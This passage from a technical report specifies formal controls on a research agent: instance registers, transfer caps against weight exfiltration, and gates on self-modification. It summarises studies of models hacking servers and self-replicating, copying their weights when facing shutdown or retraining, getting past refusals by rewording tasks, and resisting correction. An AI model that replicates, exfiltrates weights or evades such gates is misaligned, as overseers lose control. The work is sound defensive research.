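The company may find it easier to avoid the question of similarity and define an instance as any program that the agent starts, directly or through another program, and that can call or run a language model. The company's software controls the program's network connection and access to files, so it can check this before the program starts. Under this definition, a cloud job that calls the same model with different instructions is an instance, which settles a case that the company had left open. A small helper that only summarises web pages is also an instance, but a spreadsheet script without a network connection or any access to weight files is not. This definition is stricter than any of the three definitions for sub-agents, and staff will have to approve some harmless helpers.

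Each new instance $i$ gets an identifier, and the company replaces rule 2 with

$$\Box\,\big(\textit{start}(p, i) \rightarrow \textit{approved}(i) \land \textit{perm}(i) \subseteq \textit{perm}(p)\big)$$

$$\Box\,\big(|\textit{running}| \leq 5\big)$$

Here $p$ is the parent that starts the instance, and $\textit{perm}$ is a set of permissions. The condition $\textit{approved}(i)$ is true if a named employee has approved instance $i$ and the agent hasn't used that approval before. The second line limits the number of instances running at once, including the original.

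The identifiers fix two faults in the old formula. The old formula didn't connect an approval to an instance, so the agent could get approval for a harmless helper and start something else. It also required a new approval after every start, so if a manager approved two helpers together, the agent could start only one.

The cap of five matters if approval fails, for instance because an employee clicks "yes" on everything. Without it, if each instance started another every hour, one instance would become 1,024 after ten hours and almost 17 million after a day.

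The condition on permissions applies at every generation, so no descendant can do anything that the original agent couldn't. This condition is enough for permissions such as "may read this folder", but not for allowances. After the agent has opened an internal file, its searches can carry about 204 bits a day out of the company, and five instances with the same allowance could carry about 1,020. The company therefore deducts whatever allowance a child receives from its parent's.

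A new instance also inherits the highest label on anything its parent has read so far. Otherwise, an agent that has read a confidential file could write the contents into a child's instructions, and the child would start without the file's label.

### Registers and approvers

The company needs a register of instances to check either line. Each entry gives the instance's identifier, parent, machine and permissions, when its approval expires, and which employee is responsible for it. The monitoring software compares the register with evidence that the agent can't edit, such as the model server's log and the cloud provider's bill. A running instance that isn't in the register counts as the event $\textit{breach}$ in rule 6, which gives the company 60 seconds to stop everything.

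The register can also prevent some copies from working. The company's software keeps a separate key to the model server for each registered instance and attaches it to each of that instance's calls without showing it to the instance. An unregistered copy would have no key and couldn't use that server.

A company's own register doesn't help an outsider who suffers damage from an unknown agent. In *Law at the Speed of AI*, Blycha, Myint and colleagues (2026) argue that existing technical protocols can establish that an agent exists and had technical authorisation, but not who is legally responsible for it. They propose an independent register that ties each agent to at least one identified legal person, and they count an agent's copy of itself as an agent. They also want organisations to admit only registered agents, which would make it harder for an unregistered copy to buy something or open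 an account. This would not stop a copy that breaks into a server, and Blycha and colleagues list participants outside the framework among its limits.

Inside the company, no instance may approve another's helpers, since otherwise two instances could approve each other's. The employee who asked for the report is also a poor choice of approver, because refusing would delay the report. The person responsible for the machine should probably decide, with a second signature for machines outside the company. The company's software writes the request from the actual start command, so the approver doesn't have to rely on the agent's description.

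Automatic scaling can't wait for a person's approval every time demand rises. Staff have to either switch it off or approve a few instances in the morning, which the new formula allows.

### What a transfer cap protects

The rules so far apply to instances started through the company's software. A copy on somebody else's computer would never appear in the start log, but it might need weights from the company's servers. So the company could also limit how much data leaves those servers.

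Suppose the agent runs on a model with 1 TB of weights, stored on the company's own servers, and the company allows 10 GB of outgoing data in any 24 hours:

$$\Box\,\Big(\sum_{\text{sends in the last 24 hours}} \textit{size}(x) \leq 10 \text{ GB}\Big)$$

Under the cap, the weights would take 100 days to leave, or 50 if compressed to half the size. A 1 MB file with the agent's notes and instructions could leave immediately, and the cap would allow 10,000 copies of it a day. The cap applies to any 24-hour period because a cap per calendar day would let 20 GB out around midnight. It also has to cover all instances and channels together. If five instances each had their own cap, they could send out the full weights in 20 days.

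A cap on volume has the advantage of applying to any copying method. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Air, Volkov and colleagues (2026) found that agents used several programs to transfer weights, so a rule against one copying program would have missed many of these transfers. However, large transfers are normal in places that work with AI models.

The cap mostly gives the company time to detect an intrusion, which takes a median of 10 days according to a figure cited by Air and colleagues. In 10 days at the full rate, an intruder could copy out a tenth of the 1 TB, or about 100 GB. But the largest model that copied itself in their experiments, Qwen3.5-122B, takes up about 119 GB and could be copied out in 12 days. A model with 27 billion parameters takes up about 54 GB at two bytes per parameter. At half a byte per parameter, it takes up 13.5 GB and could be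 copied out in a day and a half.

The company could choose a much lower cap, since the agent mails only a few reports a day. At 100 MB a day, the 1 TB model would take 27 years to send out, and the compressed 27-billion-parameter model would take 135 days.

A cap on outgoing data doesn't protect a model that is already public. In some of Air and colleagues' runs, the agent had the target download the weights from Hugging Face, a public site for AI models, instead of transferring any from its own machine. The researchers hadn't suggested this. A cap also doesn't help if the research agent calls a model on a supplier's servers, because the company has no weights to lose. In both cases, an outsider with the notes and instructions can combine them with the same model and get something very close to the research agent. Even for a private model, 10 GB a day is more than a billion words of output,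 which somebody could use to train a smaller successor.

The company can at least keep client names, keys and passwords out of the notes labeled public. A stolen copy of those notes would then reveal how the agent works but wouldn't give anyone access to the company's systems.

### Tests of ability

Air and colleagues distinguish between a system's capability to self-replicate, which is whether it can succeed if it tries, and its propensity, which is whether it tries. Most experiments measure capability.

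Pan and colleagues explicitly told each system to start a running copy of itself. The agent ran in one software container (a lightweight virtual machine) and received a password for a service that would start a second container with its own graphics processor. It had to transfer its program and weights, install missing software, and start the model and the agent. The researchers had left some necessary packages off the installation list, so the agent had to notice the omission and fix it. A trial counted as a success if both programs were running and the new agent answered a greeting.

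Each system had ten trials, with a limit of two hours for the larger models and 40 minutes for the others. The best two succeeded in seven of ten. This is fairly good evidence of skill at an ordinary system administration task, since much of the work is copying files, running scripts and reading error messages. It provides little evidence about whether the systems could obtain a computer, because the researchers provided one.

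The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests the parts of self-replication separately. *RepliBench* (Black, Cooper Stickland and colleagues, 2025) consists of 86 tasks in 20 families, covering how to obtain resources, copy weights out of a server, set up a replica and keep it running for a long time. The first five models tested posed no credible threat of self-replication but succeeded at many of the parts. AISI found models consistently good at obtaining computing power, for example by navigating a cloud provider's website, and weaker at setting up replicas and keeping access to the machines. According to Air and colleagues, success in AISI's evaluations rose from 5% in 2023 to 60% in 2025.

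That is fast progress, but a 60% success rate on the component tests doesn't mean a model could complete the whole sequence 60% of the time. If replication took eight steps and each succeeded independently 60% of the time, the whole sequence would succeed in 1.7% of attempts. AISI doesn't claim that a model which passes every component test can replicate from start to finish.

Air and colleagues tested the complete sequence, including a break-in. The agent had to find a weakness in a web application, extract a password, log in to the server, install a model with its surrounding program and get an answer from the replica. A selection of their results against the first target:

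| Model | Released | Runs | Refusals | Working replicas | Success when it didn't refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 36 | 0 | 2 | 6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 40 | 4 | 29 | 81% |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 50 | 3 | 0 | 0% |
| GPT-5.4 | March 2026 | 82 | 46 | 12 | 33% |
| Qwen3.5-122B | not given | 124 | 77 | 9 | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | not given | 59 | 11 | 16 | 33% |

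The Qwen models copied themselves, but the Claude and GPT rows don't show self-replication under any of the definitions above, except perhaps the Beijing one. Claude and GPT can't access their own weights, so the researchers had them install Qwen3.5-122B instead. Their success rates measure how well they could install a different model on a server they had broken into.

The last column also leaves out refusals. When refusals are counted, GPT-5.4's 12 replicas amount to 15% of its runs. Leaving refusals out makes sense because the researchers chose to measure ability. They also report that rewording the task as a hacking competition or a safety evaluation could get around the Qwen models' refusals.

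In a further experiment, Qwen3.6-27B started on a machine in Canada with a single prompt. It broke into a server in the US and set up a replica there. That replica did the same to a server in Finland, and the replica in Finland did the same to one in India. The researchers stopped the chain there, after 2 hours and 41 minutes. In the laboratory version, the larger Qwen model succeeded in 6% of attempts at the third step. At that rate, an instance needs about 17 attempts on average to produce one copy. Whether such copies would multiply depends on how many attempts each one gets before somebody shuts it down, which the experiment didn't measure.

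In *Import AI 467*, Clark describes a prototype virus from researchers in Toronto, Cambridge and elsewhere that runs an open model on the graphics processors of infected computers and uses the model to work out how to infect more. According to The Straits Times' *AI models may soon self-replicate without access to data centres*, Anthropic reported in October 2026 that models with fewer than 30 billion parameters could carry out the individual steps of spreading between much weaker devices, such as smart ovens and Android TV boxes, but struggled with the whole sequence. GLM-5.2 and stronger models completed it in simplified tests that left out some of the security steps. Anthropic expects small models to complete the sequence by the end of 2026 if they keep improving at the same rate.

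Air and colleagues note that while these abilities grew, Anthropic dropped autonomous replication from the thresholds that trigger its stricter safeguards, and OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer holds up releases.

### Tests of tendency

To find out whether an agent would copy itself without being told to, researchers have to give it another task and a reason to replicate. The Shanghai laboratory used Kubernetes, software that runs programs across a group of computers. In its first scenario, the agent had to keep a service running as demand changed, and the instructions didn't mention replication. As Liu and colleagues summarise the results, larger models within a family tended to replicate more, but some very capable models kept to their limits throughout. Some models replicated less when resources were scarce. Threats of shutdown could bring replication back even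 when the instructions prohibited it.

In the second scenario, an automated process kept shutting down the agent's instances. Under its prompt, the agent's primary mission was to keep its service continuously available, and it had to take appropriate measures if the number of instances fell. Liu and colleagues recorded two levels of replication. At the lower level, the agent launched at least one more instance, in either its existing group or a new one. At the higher level, it set up a new group that the automated process didn't touch.

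Of the 21 model variants, 18 reached the lower level at least once, but only 7 reached the higher one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the higher level most often, in 70% of trials, and in 40% with extended reasoning. Qwen-2.5-72B reached the lower level in 80% of trials but never the higher one, because it kept adding instances to the group that the process was shrinking. The share of variants that count as replicating is therefore 86% or 33%, depending on which level the definition requires.

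Neither figure is a good measure of a wish to survive. The prompt demanded continuous service, and setting up a new group was the obvious way to provide it. Liu and colleagues themselves call the higher level "task completion". A human administrator with the same instructions might well have done the same thing. The test does show that agents will start more instances when this helps with a task and nobody has forbidden it, and some started far more than they needed. (The test also doesn't fit the report's own definition. Claude and GPT-4o run only on their developers' servers, so the new groups can't have contained their weights.)

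Pan and colleagues report cases in which a system working on an unrelated task detected that people intended to shut it down and copied itself to another machine without being explicitly told to. Air and colleagues cite an experiment in which Greenblatt and others trained Claude 3 Opus on documents indicating that it would be retrained to comply with harmful requests. The model then copied out its own weights in 35% to 80% of trials, compared with 0.5% in the control condition.

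These experiments show that certain situations can produce the behaviour, but not how often those situations occur in normal use. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations. That is reassuring about the models it tested, although an evaluation can only find attempts in the situations it includes. The result about shutdown threats is the most useful for the company because it suggests that a sentence in the agent's instructions is not enough to enforce rule 2.

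### How realistic the tests are

The common criticism of all these experiments is that copying is easier in a laboratory than outside it. Air and colleagues largely agree. Each of their targets had one simple weakness and no firewall, intrusion detection or limit on repeated attempts. The web applications stored a password for the whole server, which real ones rarely do. The prompt gave the target's name, and the target had graphics processors and enough free disk space. Few servers on the internet have suitable processors. Air and colleagues think finding one that is also vulnerable is probably the main bottleneck, but they didn't test that step.

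So an 81% success rate in the laboratory could correspond to a very low one on the open internet. The laboratory rate could also be lower than what a determined attacker would achieve, because the researchers didn't train any model for the task or tune the surrounding software.

The criticism applies much less to the research agent. The company lets it start jobs on rented cloud computers and gives it an account to pay for them, so it doesn't need to search for a vulnerable server or steal a password. Pan and colleagues' set-up, in which the researchers hand over access to a second machine, looks artificial as a model of an escape but is quite close to this agent's normal work. The company should therefore assume the agent can start a copy on its cloud account, and set the account itself to reject any start command without a registered approval.

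## Writing a limit on self-modification

Rule 3 of the research agent's draft lets the agent change its notes and no other part of itself:

$$\Box\,(\textit{modify}(x) \rightarrow x = \textit{notes})$$

The rule has two gaps. Nobody has listed the agent's parts, so the logging software can't identify which file changes count as $\textit{modify}$ events. The agent is also allowed to write anything in its notes, including "small jobs don't need approval".

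### What "itself" covers

At least six things shape what the agent does in later tasks. Skalse's original example was a ban on an AI system modifying its own source code, which covers only some of them:

| Part | Example of a change | Does a ban on editing source code cover it? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Training the model on the agent's own accepted reports | No |
| Program | Removing the step that asks for approval | Yes |
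| Instructions | Deleting "ask before you start a job" | Not if they are in a text file |
| Memory | Noting that small jobs don't need approval | No |
| Tools | Saving a script for later tasks to run | Unclear, because the script is new code |
| Procedure that accepts changes | Deleting a test that new versions keep failing | Only if the test counts as source code |

The ban would therefore let the agent give itself new instructions through its notes. An agent can also use memory to improve itself. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let agents rewrite their own programs over many rounds, and some of the agents gave themselves a memory file. One file contained a record of which earlier versions had performed best, an explanation of why the latest had got worse, and a plan for the next. Later versions consulted the file before they edited any code.

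Researchers divide an agent into parts in different ways. *On the Statistical Limits of Self-Improving Agents* (Wang, Dorchen and Jin, 2025) uses five parts: the learning procedure, the range of functions the agent can represent, its architecture, the machine and memory it runs on, and the part that decides which changes to try and accept. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) defines a policy as a rule that maps the agent's whole history to its next action. Under that definition, an ordinary learning algorithm doesn't modify itself as it learns, because the rule already includes how it learns. By the same reasoning, the research agent doesn't modify itself when it writes a note, as long as the program that reads the notes stays the same.

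That definition is too narrow for the company. Counting anything that changes later behaviour would be too broad, because it would include reading a web page. The company instead defines a part of the agent as anything that still exists after a task ends and that a later task loads, runs or uses to judge changes, which a program can check. An old report is therefore part of the agent if a later task reads it, and the agent could leave itself instructions there. To prevent this, the company blocks the agent from opening files it wrote itself, apart from its notes and saved scripts, unless a person attaches them to a task.

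### Which agents accept harmful changes

Whether an agent would make a harmful change to itself depends partly on how it values the future. Everitt and colleagues studied idealised agents that maximise expected utility, with later steps counting a little less, and that can replace their own policy or utility function with any action. They compared three ways of calculating the value of an action:

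| Agent | Utility function it uses to judge the future | Policy it expects to follow later | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | The one it will have then | Either | It gives itself an easy goal and then cares only about surviving |
| Ignorant | The current one | The current one | It damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | The current one | The one it will have then | It resists correction |

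Suppose an agent earns 0.6 per step from honest work, the maximum per step is 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. Continuing to work is then worth $0.6/(1-0.9) = 6$. The agent could instead adopt a utility function that gives 1 whatever happens. It would then have no reason to work well, and would earn only 0.1 per step by its original utility function.

The hedonistic agent values this change at $1/(1-0.9) = 10$ and makes it. The ignorant agent assumes it will keep working as before, so it values both options at 6 and may pick either. The realistic agent counts 0.6 for the current step and 0.1 for each later one, which comes to $0.6 + 0.9 \times 1 = 1.5$, so it declines.

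Everitt and colleagues proved that a realistic agent with an optimal initial policy makes only changes that leave it acting optimally by its original utility function. This holds even if the agent can make any change at any time and has no built-in penalty for self-modification. The theorem assumes that the agent correctly predicts the effects of its changes, and it doesn't cover tampering with the agent's inputs. A chess agent that would never change its own goal might still change the chess program so that it reports a win.

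The realistic agent poses the most awkward risk for a developer. If the developer gives it the wrong utility function and later wants to replace that function, the agent will try to prevent the change, because its future self would then pursue something else.

Nobody knows which of these value functions, if any, describes an agent built on a language model, so the company can't rely on the agent's own reluctance to change. It can require that staff are always able to change the agent:

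$$\Box\,(\textit{staff edit}(x) \rightarrow \Diamond_{\leq 60}\; \textit{in force}(x))$$

Any change that staff make must take effect within 60 seconds. As with the shutdown rule, a proof that this will happen is useful only if it doesn't assume that the agent cooperates.

### Parts that may not change

The simplest limit names the parts that the agent must leave alone:

$$\Box\,(\textit{modify}(x) \rightarrow x \notin \textit{protected})$$

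For the research agent, the protected parts are the weights, the program, the built-in tools and the procedure that accepts changes. Because the formula depends on the log, a change could go undetected if a cloud job overwrote a file without producing a $\textit{modify}$ event. The company also keeps a fingerprint of each protected file, a short number that in practice changes whenever the contents do. Before each task, a program that the agent cannot access compares the files with their fingerprints.

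The acceptance procedure, or gate, needs this protection most, since an agent that can lower the standard for acceptance can get any later change accepted. Wang and colleagues prove their guarantees only for the case where the gate stays intact. They point out that if the agent may edit the gate, another gate has to check those edits, and so on. They suggest making the gate unchangeable, enforcing it from outside, or requiring every edit to the gate to preserve the same limit, but they don't claim to have fully solved the problem. For an office agent, an unchangeable gate is a minor restriction.

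Holding these parts fixed still leaves an agent a lot of room to improve. In *Hyperagents*, each agent was a Python program with one part that did tasks and another that rewrote the whole program, including itself. The underlying language models and the evaluation were fixed, and in the main experiments the rule for choosing which version to modify next was fixed too. The agents' code ran in software containers with a restricted workspace and no general access to outside networks.

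Under these restrictions, the agents' median score at predicting which research papers a conference would accept rose from 0 to 0.71 over 100 rounds. The initial zero is misleading because the first version gave its answers in the wrong format. Their score at designing rewards for a simulated robot rose from 0.06 to 0.37. The rewriting part was also useful on a new kind of task, grading Olympiad mathematics solutions. After 50 rounds, versions taken from these runs produced agents that scored 0.63, while agents produced by the original rewriting part still scored 0. These figures measure performance, so they don't show how much harm the restrictions prevented.

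### Changes that need approval

The agent sometimes finds that its instructions are out of date. It may propose a new text, and a person decides:

$$\Box\,(\textit{modify}(\textit{instructions}, x') \rightarrow \textit{approved}(x'))$$

Here $x'$ is the complete new text, because harmless-looking changes can combine badly. In March a manager might approve "jobs that cost less than €50 are small". In June another manager might approve "small jobs need no separate request", with the old limit of €5 in mind. Someone who reads the whole text might notice that jobs under €50 would no longer need a separate request. The company's software then installs exactly the text the person approved.

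This works for changes that happen a few times a month, but not for the notes, which the agent writes after most of its tasks.

### Proof of benefit and proof of safety

For frequent changes, the company can state a property that every new version must have and let a program check it. Suppose the company wants the agent to save the scripts it writes for routine calculations. The agent may save a script $x'$ only if a condition $\varphi$ holds:

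$$\Box\,(\textit{modify}(\textit{scripts}, x') \rightarrow \varphi(x'))$$

A suitable $\varphi$ is that the script opens no network connection, starts no other program and reads only the files the agent passes to it.

The best-known design of this form is the Gödel machine, which the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed in 2003. It can rewrite any part of its own code, including the program it uses to search for proofs. It makes a change only after proving that the change gives higher expected utility than keeping its current code and continuing to search for a better rewrite. The proof can account for uncertainty with a probabilistic model of the world. In practice, nobody can supply a good enough model of a complex learning system or find the proofs.

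Proving that a change raises utility does not show that the change is safe. In the section on rewards, policy D scored higher than the leak-free policy A even after a heavy penalty for leaks. If utility means that score, a Gödel machine that follows A could correctly prove that D is better and would switch to it, even though D leaks.

A new script can be proved safe without being an improvement. It can satisfy $\varphi$ even if it runs slightly slower than the old one, and the company can check its usefulness with ordinary tests. So the gate should require evidence for the property in the safety specification, and higher utility can never make up for a missing proof.

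The property might also concern how the agent responds to later corrections. Wang, Dorchen and Jin (2026), in *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One*, call an agent "teachable" if it can still learn from new human feedback after any sequence of permitted changes. They worry about an agent that gradually gives less weight to corrections while staying fully sensitive to task reward. Its reports would remain good, so ordinary tests wouldn't reveal the problem. One of their suggested tests measures how much a fixed batch of corrections changes the agent's behaviour. Their claim that self-modifying agents have an incentive to become less teachable is a hypothesis, supported experimentally by a small synthetic study. But the test takes little effort. After each change to the agent's instructions, staff can give it twenty new orders that contradict its habits and count how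 many it follows.

### Statistical certificates and an error budget

Proofs are out of reach for most properties of a language model, so Wu, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Statistical Gödel Machines*, replace the proof of benefit with a statistical certificate. The procedure has five steps:

1. The agent proposes a change and may try it out on development data.
2. The software freezes the new version, the current version and the scoring rule.
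3. It fixes the largest acceptable chance of wrongly accepting this change, $\alpha_k$ for the $k$-th test.
4. It runs both versions on fresh examples and adopts the new one only if the evidence is strong enough for that $\alpha_k$.
5. It records the test, even if the change failed or something interrupted the test.

If the values of $\alpha_k$ add up to at most $\delta$, the chance of ever adopting a change that isn't an improvement is at most $\delta$, because the chance that at least one of several events happens is never greater than the sum of their chances. This bound holds however many changes the agent proposes, and even if it learns from earlier results, as long as each test is valid given everything that came before it.

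To spread a total of 0.05 over an unlimited number of edits, the software can make each share proportional to $1/k^2$. Since $1 + \frac{1}{4} + \frac{1}{9} + \dots = \frac{\pi^2}{6}$, the shares are

$$\alpha_k = \frac{6 \times 0.05}{\pi^2 k^2} \approx \frac{0.0304}{k^2}.$$

The alternative is to test every edit at 0.05. The last column shows what can then happen if all the edits are harmful and each independently has a 5% chance of passing:

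| Edit | Share of the budget | Total used so far | Chance of at least one wrong acceptance without a shared budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0304 | 0.0304 | 5% |
| 2 | 0.0076 | 0.0380 | 10% |
| 3 | 0.0034 | 0.0414 | 14% |
| 10 | 0.0003 | 0.0471 | 40% |
| 100 | 0.000003 | 0.0497 | 99% |

The 40% is close to a worst case, because clearly harmful edits usually pass less than 5% of the time and some proposals are good. In simulations with a mixture of good, useless and harmful proposals, Wu and colleagues found at least one wrong acceptance in 3.4% to 4.0% of runs when they tested every edit at 0.05. With a shared budget, divided by a slightly different formula, the rate was 0.15% to 0.2%. Nearly all of the difference came from edits that had no effect. The shared budget also made the system miss useful edits more often and required more testing, but its guarantee still holds if nearly all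 the proposals are bad.

Their test on an image classifier shows the need for fresh data more clearly. The procedure first accepted a change that raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points. The next candidate had gained 0.4 points on the development data, but on 25,000 fresh draws it did very slightly worse than the current version, so the procedure rejected it.

Later edits need more evidence. Suppose an edit improves the success rate by 5 percentage points and the company wants an 80% chance of accepting it. By Wu and colleagues' formula for one simple test, about 7,900 test tasks are enough for the first edit and about 13,500 for the tenth. Running that many is feasible for an image classifier but harder for the research agent, whose tasks take hours.

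The count $k$ includes failed attempts. If the agent could restart the count, it would get a new share of 0.0304 each time, so the record of past tests should be one of the protected parts. Wu and colleagues similarly keep the evaluator, the test data and the accounting in a layer that can't be rewritten by changes to the agent.

Their certificate, like Schmidhuber's proof, concerns improvement on a chosen score. The company could use the leak probability as the score, but it would have to choose carefully what to compare each version with. It doesn't need each edit to make leaks rarer, so it might accept any edit that raises the probability by no more than 0.0001 over the previous version. An agent that starts at 0.0005 could then reach 0.0015 after ten edits, above the limit of 0.001, even if the company never wrongly accepted an edit. Wu and colleagues mention earlier research by Feng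 and others, who studied this problem in updates to medical software and called it "bio-creep". The company can prevent it by comparing every version with the fixed limit of 0.001.

### What an automatic gate can guarantee

In *The Self-Improvement Problem*, Moser, Frolov and colleagues (2026) modeled agents as computer programs. A program's true score $J$ is 1 if it eventually stops and outputs 1 on a fixed input, and 0 otherwise. An automatic gate $V(p, q)$ must always reach a decision on whether program $q$ may replace program $p$. The gate is *sound* if it accepts only improvements and *complete* if it accepts every improvement. They proved that no gate is both sound and complete.

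The proof constructs a program that defeats the gate. Let $p$ be a program with score 0. The candidate $q$ contains a copy of the gate and uses it to find out whether the gate would accept $q$ itself. If so, $q$ outputs 0, and otherwise it outputs 1:

- If the gate accepts $q$, then $J(q) = 0$, so it has accepted a change that is no improvement.
- If the gate rejects $q$, then $J(q) = 1$, so it has rejected a real improvement.

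A standard theorem guarantees that a program can refer to its own code in this way. For a single gate, the result is close to a well-known general limit on what programs can decide about other programs. Moser and colleagues also proved that no gate can do the easier task of finding just one improvement whenever a list of proposals contains one. Adding randomness doesn't help if the gate must be right at least two-thirds of the time. Keeping the gate secret makes the bad candidate harder to find, but it still exists. The theorems don't cover gates that consult a person.

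The guarantee holds again if the gate considers a fixed number of proposals, each produced within a time limit, and scores each by its output within $T$ steps. Let the score $J_T$ be 1 if a program outputs 1 in that time and 0 otherwise. The gate can then run every proposal for $T$ steps and choose one that improves $J_T$, if there is one. The proof relied on a candidate that runs the gate inside itself, which fails here because the gate needs more than $T$ steps and the candidate can't finish in time.

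However, this guarantee only covers $J_T$. Suppose the first version solves all ten tasks, but too slowly for the time limit, so its measured score is 0. Each update makes one of the slow tasks fast and breaks another. After five updates, the measured score has risen to 5 and the true score has fallen from 10 to 5, even though every update passed the gate correctly by raising the measured score. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally retesting with a longer time limit, which would reveal the loss. The research agent could have the same problem with a note that says "from 1 December, small jobs don't need approval", because no test that simulates a week in October would detect the note's effect.

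The impossibility theorem is less discouraging for safety than for progress, because the company needs only a sound gate. A gate that rejects everything is sound, but one that checks proofs can be both sound and useful. Moser and colleagues show that a proof-checking gate such as a Gödel machine's must miss infinitely many real improvements. The checker for the research agent's scripts can therefore reject any script that contains a network command, even if the script would never reach that command. This blocks some harmless scripts, but the company doesn't have to predict what each script will do.

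### Changes within a bounded class

For the notes, the company can decide in advance what they may contain:

$$\Box\,(\textit{modify}(\textit{notes}, x') \rightarrow x' \in N)$$

The set $N$ might consist of the $3^{50}$ notes files that the agent can produce by marking each of 50 information sources in a table as reliable, unreliable or moved. None of these files contains free text, so the agent has to propose a change to its instructions to record something in its own words.

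A small class also makes test results more trustworthy. If the company tests one notes file chosen beforehand, about 740 tasks are enough to estimate the agent's error rate to within 5 percentage points with 95% confidence. But the agent may try many versions and keep the one that happens to do well in the tests. For the same accuracy and confidence across every possible file at once, a standard bound requires about 11,700 tasks for the table of 50 sources and about 2.2 million for free text of 2,000 bytes.

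Wang and colleagues prove a general version of this for agents that can change how they learn. The capacity of a family of predictors is, roughly, the largest number of examples for which the family can fit every possible set of answers. A polynomial of degree 19, for instance, can separate any 20 points on a line into two groups, even if the groups are random, so a perfect score on 20 examples is no evidence that the predictor has learned anything.

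Their theorem is that learning from a limited sample works reliably, whatever the source of the data, if and only if the combined family of all predictors the agent could reach by modifying itself has bounded capacity. Limiting each version separately isn't enough, because many small families can add up to one with unlimited capacity. An agent that increases its capacity a little whenever this improves its test score can therefore lose the ability to learn a task that it could have learned at the start.

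One proposal is a gate that accepts a self-modification only if it meets two conditions. The new version must belong to a family of limited capacity fixed in advance, and it must beat the old version on separate validation data by a margin large enough to cover the sampling error plus a chosen amount $\tau$. With high probability, every accepted change then lowers the true error rate by at least $\tau$. If the agent starts with an error rate of 30%, the best predictor in the family has 10%, and $\tau$ is 2 percentage points, the gate can accept at most ten changes.

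All of this assumes that the data keep coming from the same source, which is a poor assumption for an agent that reads web pages written by strangers. Low capacity also doesn't guarantee safety. A switch that turns approvals off has only two settings, so adding it to the notes would hardly increase their capacity. The company has to choose $N$ so that every member is harmless, and the table of sources meets this requirement better than free text. An agent that wrongly marks a good database as unreliable will write a worse report, but it won't start an unapproved job.

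### When an accepted change becomes unsafe

A change can pass every test and become unsafe later because something else changed. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Must Survive Self-Improvement*, studied this with small programs that decide whether an action is permitted, for example by checking whether a user has consented to a publication. They started with correct programs and had language models edit them repeatedly, mostly to make them more efficient. In each round the model wrote two new versions, and a selection rule decided which version would run next.

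A typical optimisation was to reuse the result of an earlier permission check instead of checking again before every action. This was safe until the researchers introduced a new kind of permission, which could be withdrawn without changing the record that the program monitored. Of the 24 programs that GPT-5.6 Sol had optimised, 22 then allowed unauthorised actions, although they had passed all the original tests. The unedited programs, which checked every time, remained correct.

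The researchers then combined their tasks with parts of two existing systems for self-improvement, which keep an archive of past versions and their scores. In 22 of 48 histories, an unsafe program stayed in use up to the hundredth round because its old score was still the highest. Each of those archives contained a correct program. Two further experiments compared what should run when every candidate fails, and which version the language model should edit to repair a failure:

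| Decision | Option with more failures | Option with fewer failures |
|---|---|---|
| Which scores to use, 48 histories after 60 edits | Old scores: 22 unsafe | Scores from new tests: 0 unsafe |
| What to run when all candidates fail, 14 cases | The current program: 14 unsafe | The original program: 0 unsafe |
| What to edit, 42 failed programs after 6 rounds | The current program: 14 unsafe | The original program: 1 unsafe |

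The new tests missed some unsafe programs. On separate tests that combined events in unfamiliar ways, 3 of the 48 programs chosen with new scores were unsafe, compared with 25 of those chosen with old scores. Retesting the version about to run reduced the number of unsafe programs in use to zero on the main tests, but retesting only the version that the language model was about to edit left that number unchanged.

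With full testing from the start, or a return to an earlier version that passed, all the final programs in the main study were correct and still cost over 43% less to run on average. This figure excludes the cost of the tests, which could exceed the savings for a program that runs only a few times. The tasks were also easier than most in one important respect, because each began with a correct program and the researchers knew exactly which actions were permitted. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their conclusions depend on correct tests.

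For the research agent, this is a reason not to check changes only when the agent makes them. Let $v$ be a complete version of the agent, with its instructions, scripts and notes. The company adds a rule about what may run:

$$\Box\,(\textit{running}(v) \rightarrow \textit{passes}(v, \textit{current tests}))$$

Whenever staff change a rule, a tool or somebody's permissions, they update the tests. Earlier passes no longer count, so every stored version must be retested. If the current version fails and the original passes, the software goes back to the original. If no version passes, the agent stays switched off until staff repair it.

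## Translating specifications from plain language and learning them from behaviour

An engineer wrote all of the research agent's rules so far by hand. This works for a few rules that apply everywhere, but each of the company's projects also has its own rules in English, such as "do not contact anyone outside the project without approval". People who can write temporal logic are scarce and expensive. Many organisations therefore skip formal analysis or restrict it to a few requirements, according to Newcomb and Ochoa (2026), in *Automatic Translation of Unstructured Requirements into Linear Temporal Logic*. A formula can come from four sources:

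| Source | Procedure | What it needs | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert | Reads the policy and writes the formula | Someone who knows both the logic and the company's work | Too slow for many rules, and overlooks cases |
| Language model | Turns a sentence into a formula | A clear sentence and a fixed event vocabulary | A well-formed formula with the wrong meaning |
| Learning algorithm | Searches for a rule that fits recorded runs | Runs with labels, or runs by people who follow the rule | A rule that fits the runs by accident |
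| AI drafts, people audit | A model proposes formulas and staff check each one | Reviewers with time to read everything | Reviewers accept a plausible mistake |

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* places hand-written rules for limited properties at level 3 on its scale of specifications, and rules that people assemble from audited AI-written parts at level 5. The scale measures how much safety each approach would bring if it succeeded, so a higher level doesn't mean fewer mistakes.

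### One sentence and three formulas

Let $\textit{contact}$ be the event that the agent sends a message to someone outside the project. The company's drafts for starting new instances suggest three translations of the project rule. In the first, one approval covers every later message:

$$A: \quad (\neg \textit{contact} \;\mathcal{U}\; \textit{approve}) \;\lor\; \Box\, \neg \textit{contact}.$$

In the second, the agent needs a new approval after each message:

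$$B: \quad A \land \Box\,(\textit{contact} \rightarrow \bigcirc A).$$

The trace "approve, contact, contact" tells them apart, because it satisfies $A$ and violates $B$. The third formula ties each approval to one message:

$$C: \quad \Box\,(\textit{contact}(m) \rightarrow \textit{approved}(m))$$

As with instances, $\textit{approved}(m)$ requires an unused approval from a named employee for that message.

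| Trace | $A$ | $B$ | $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|
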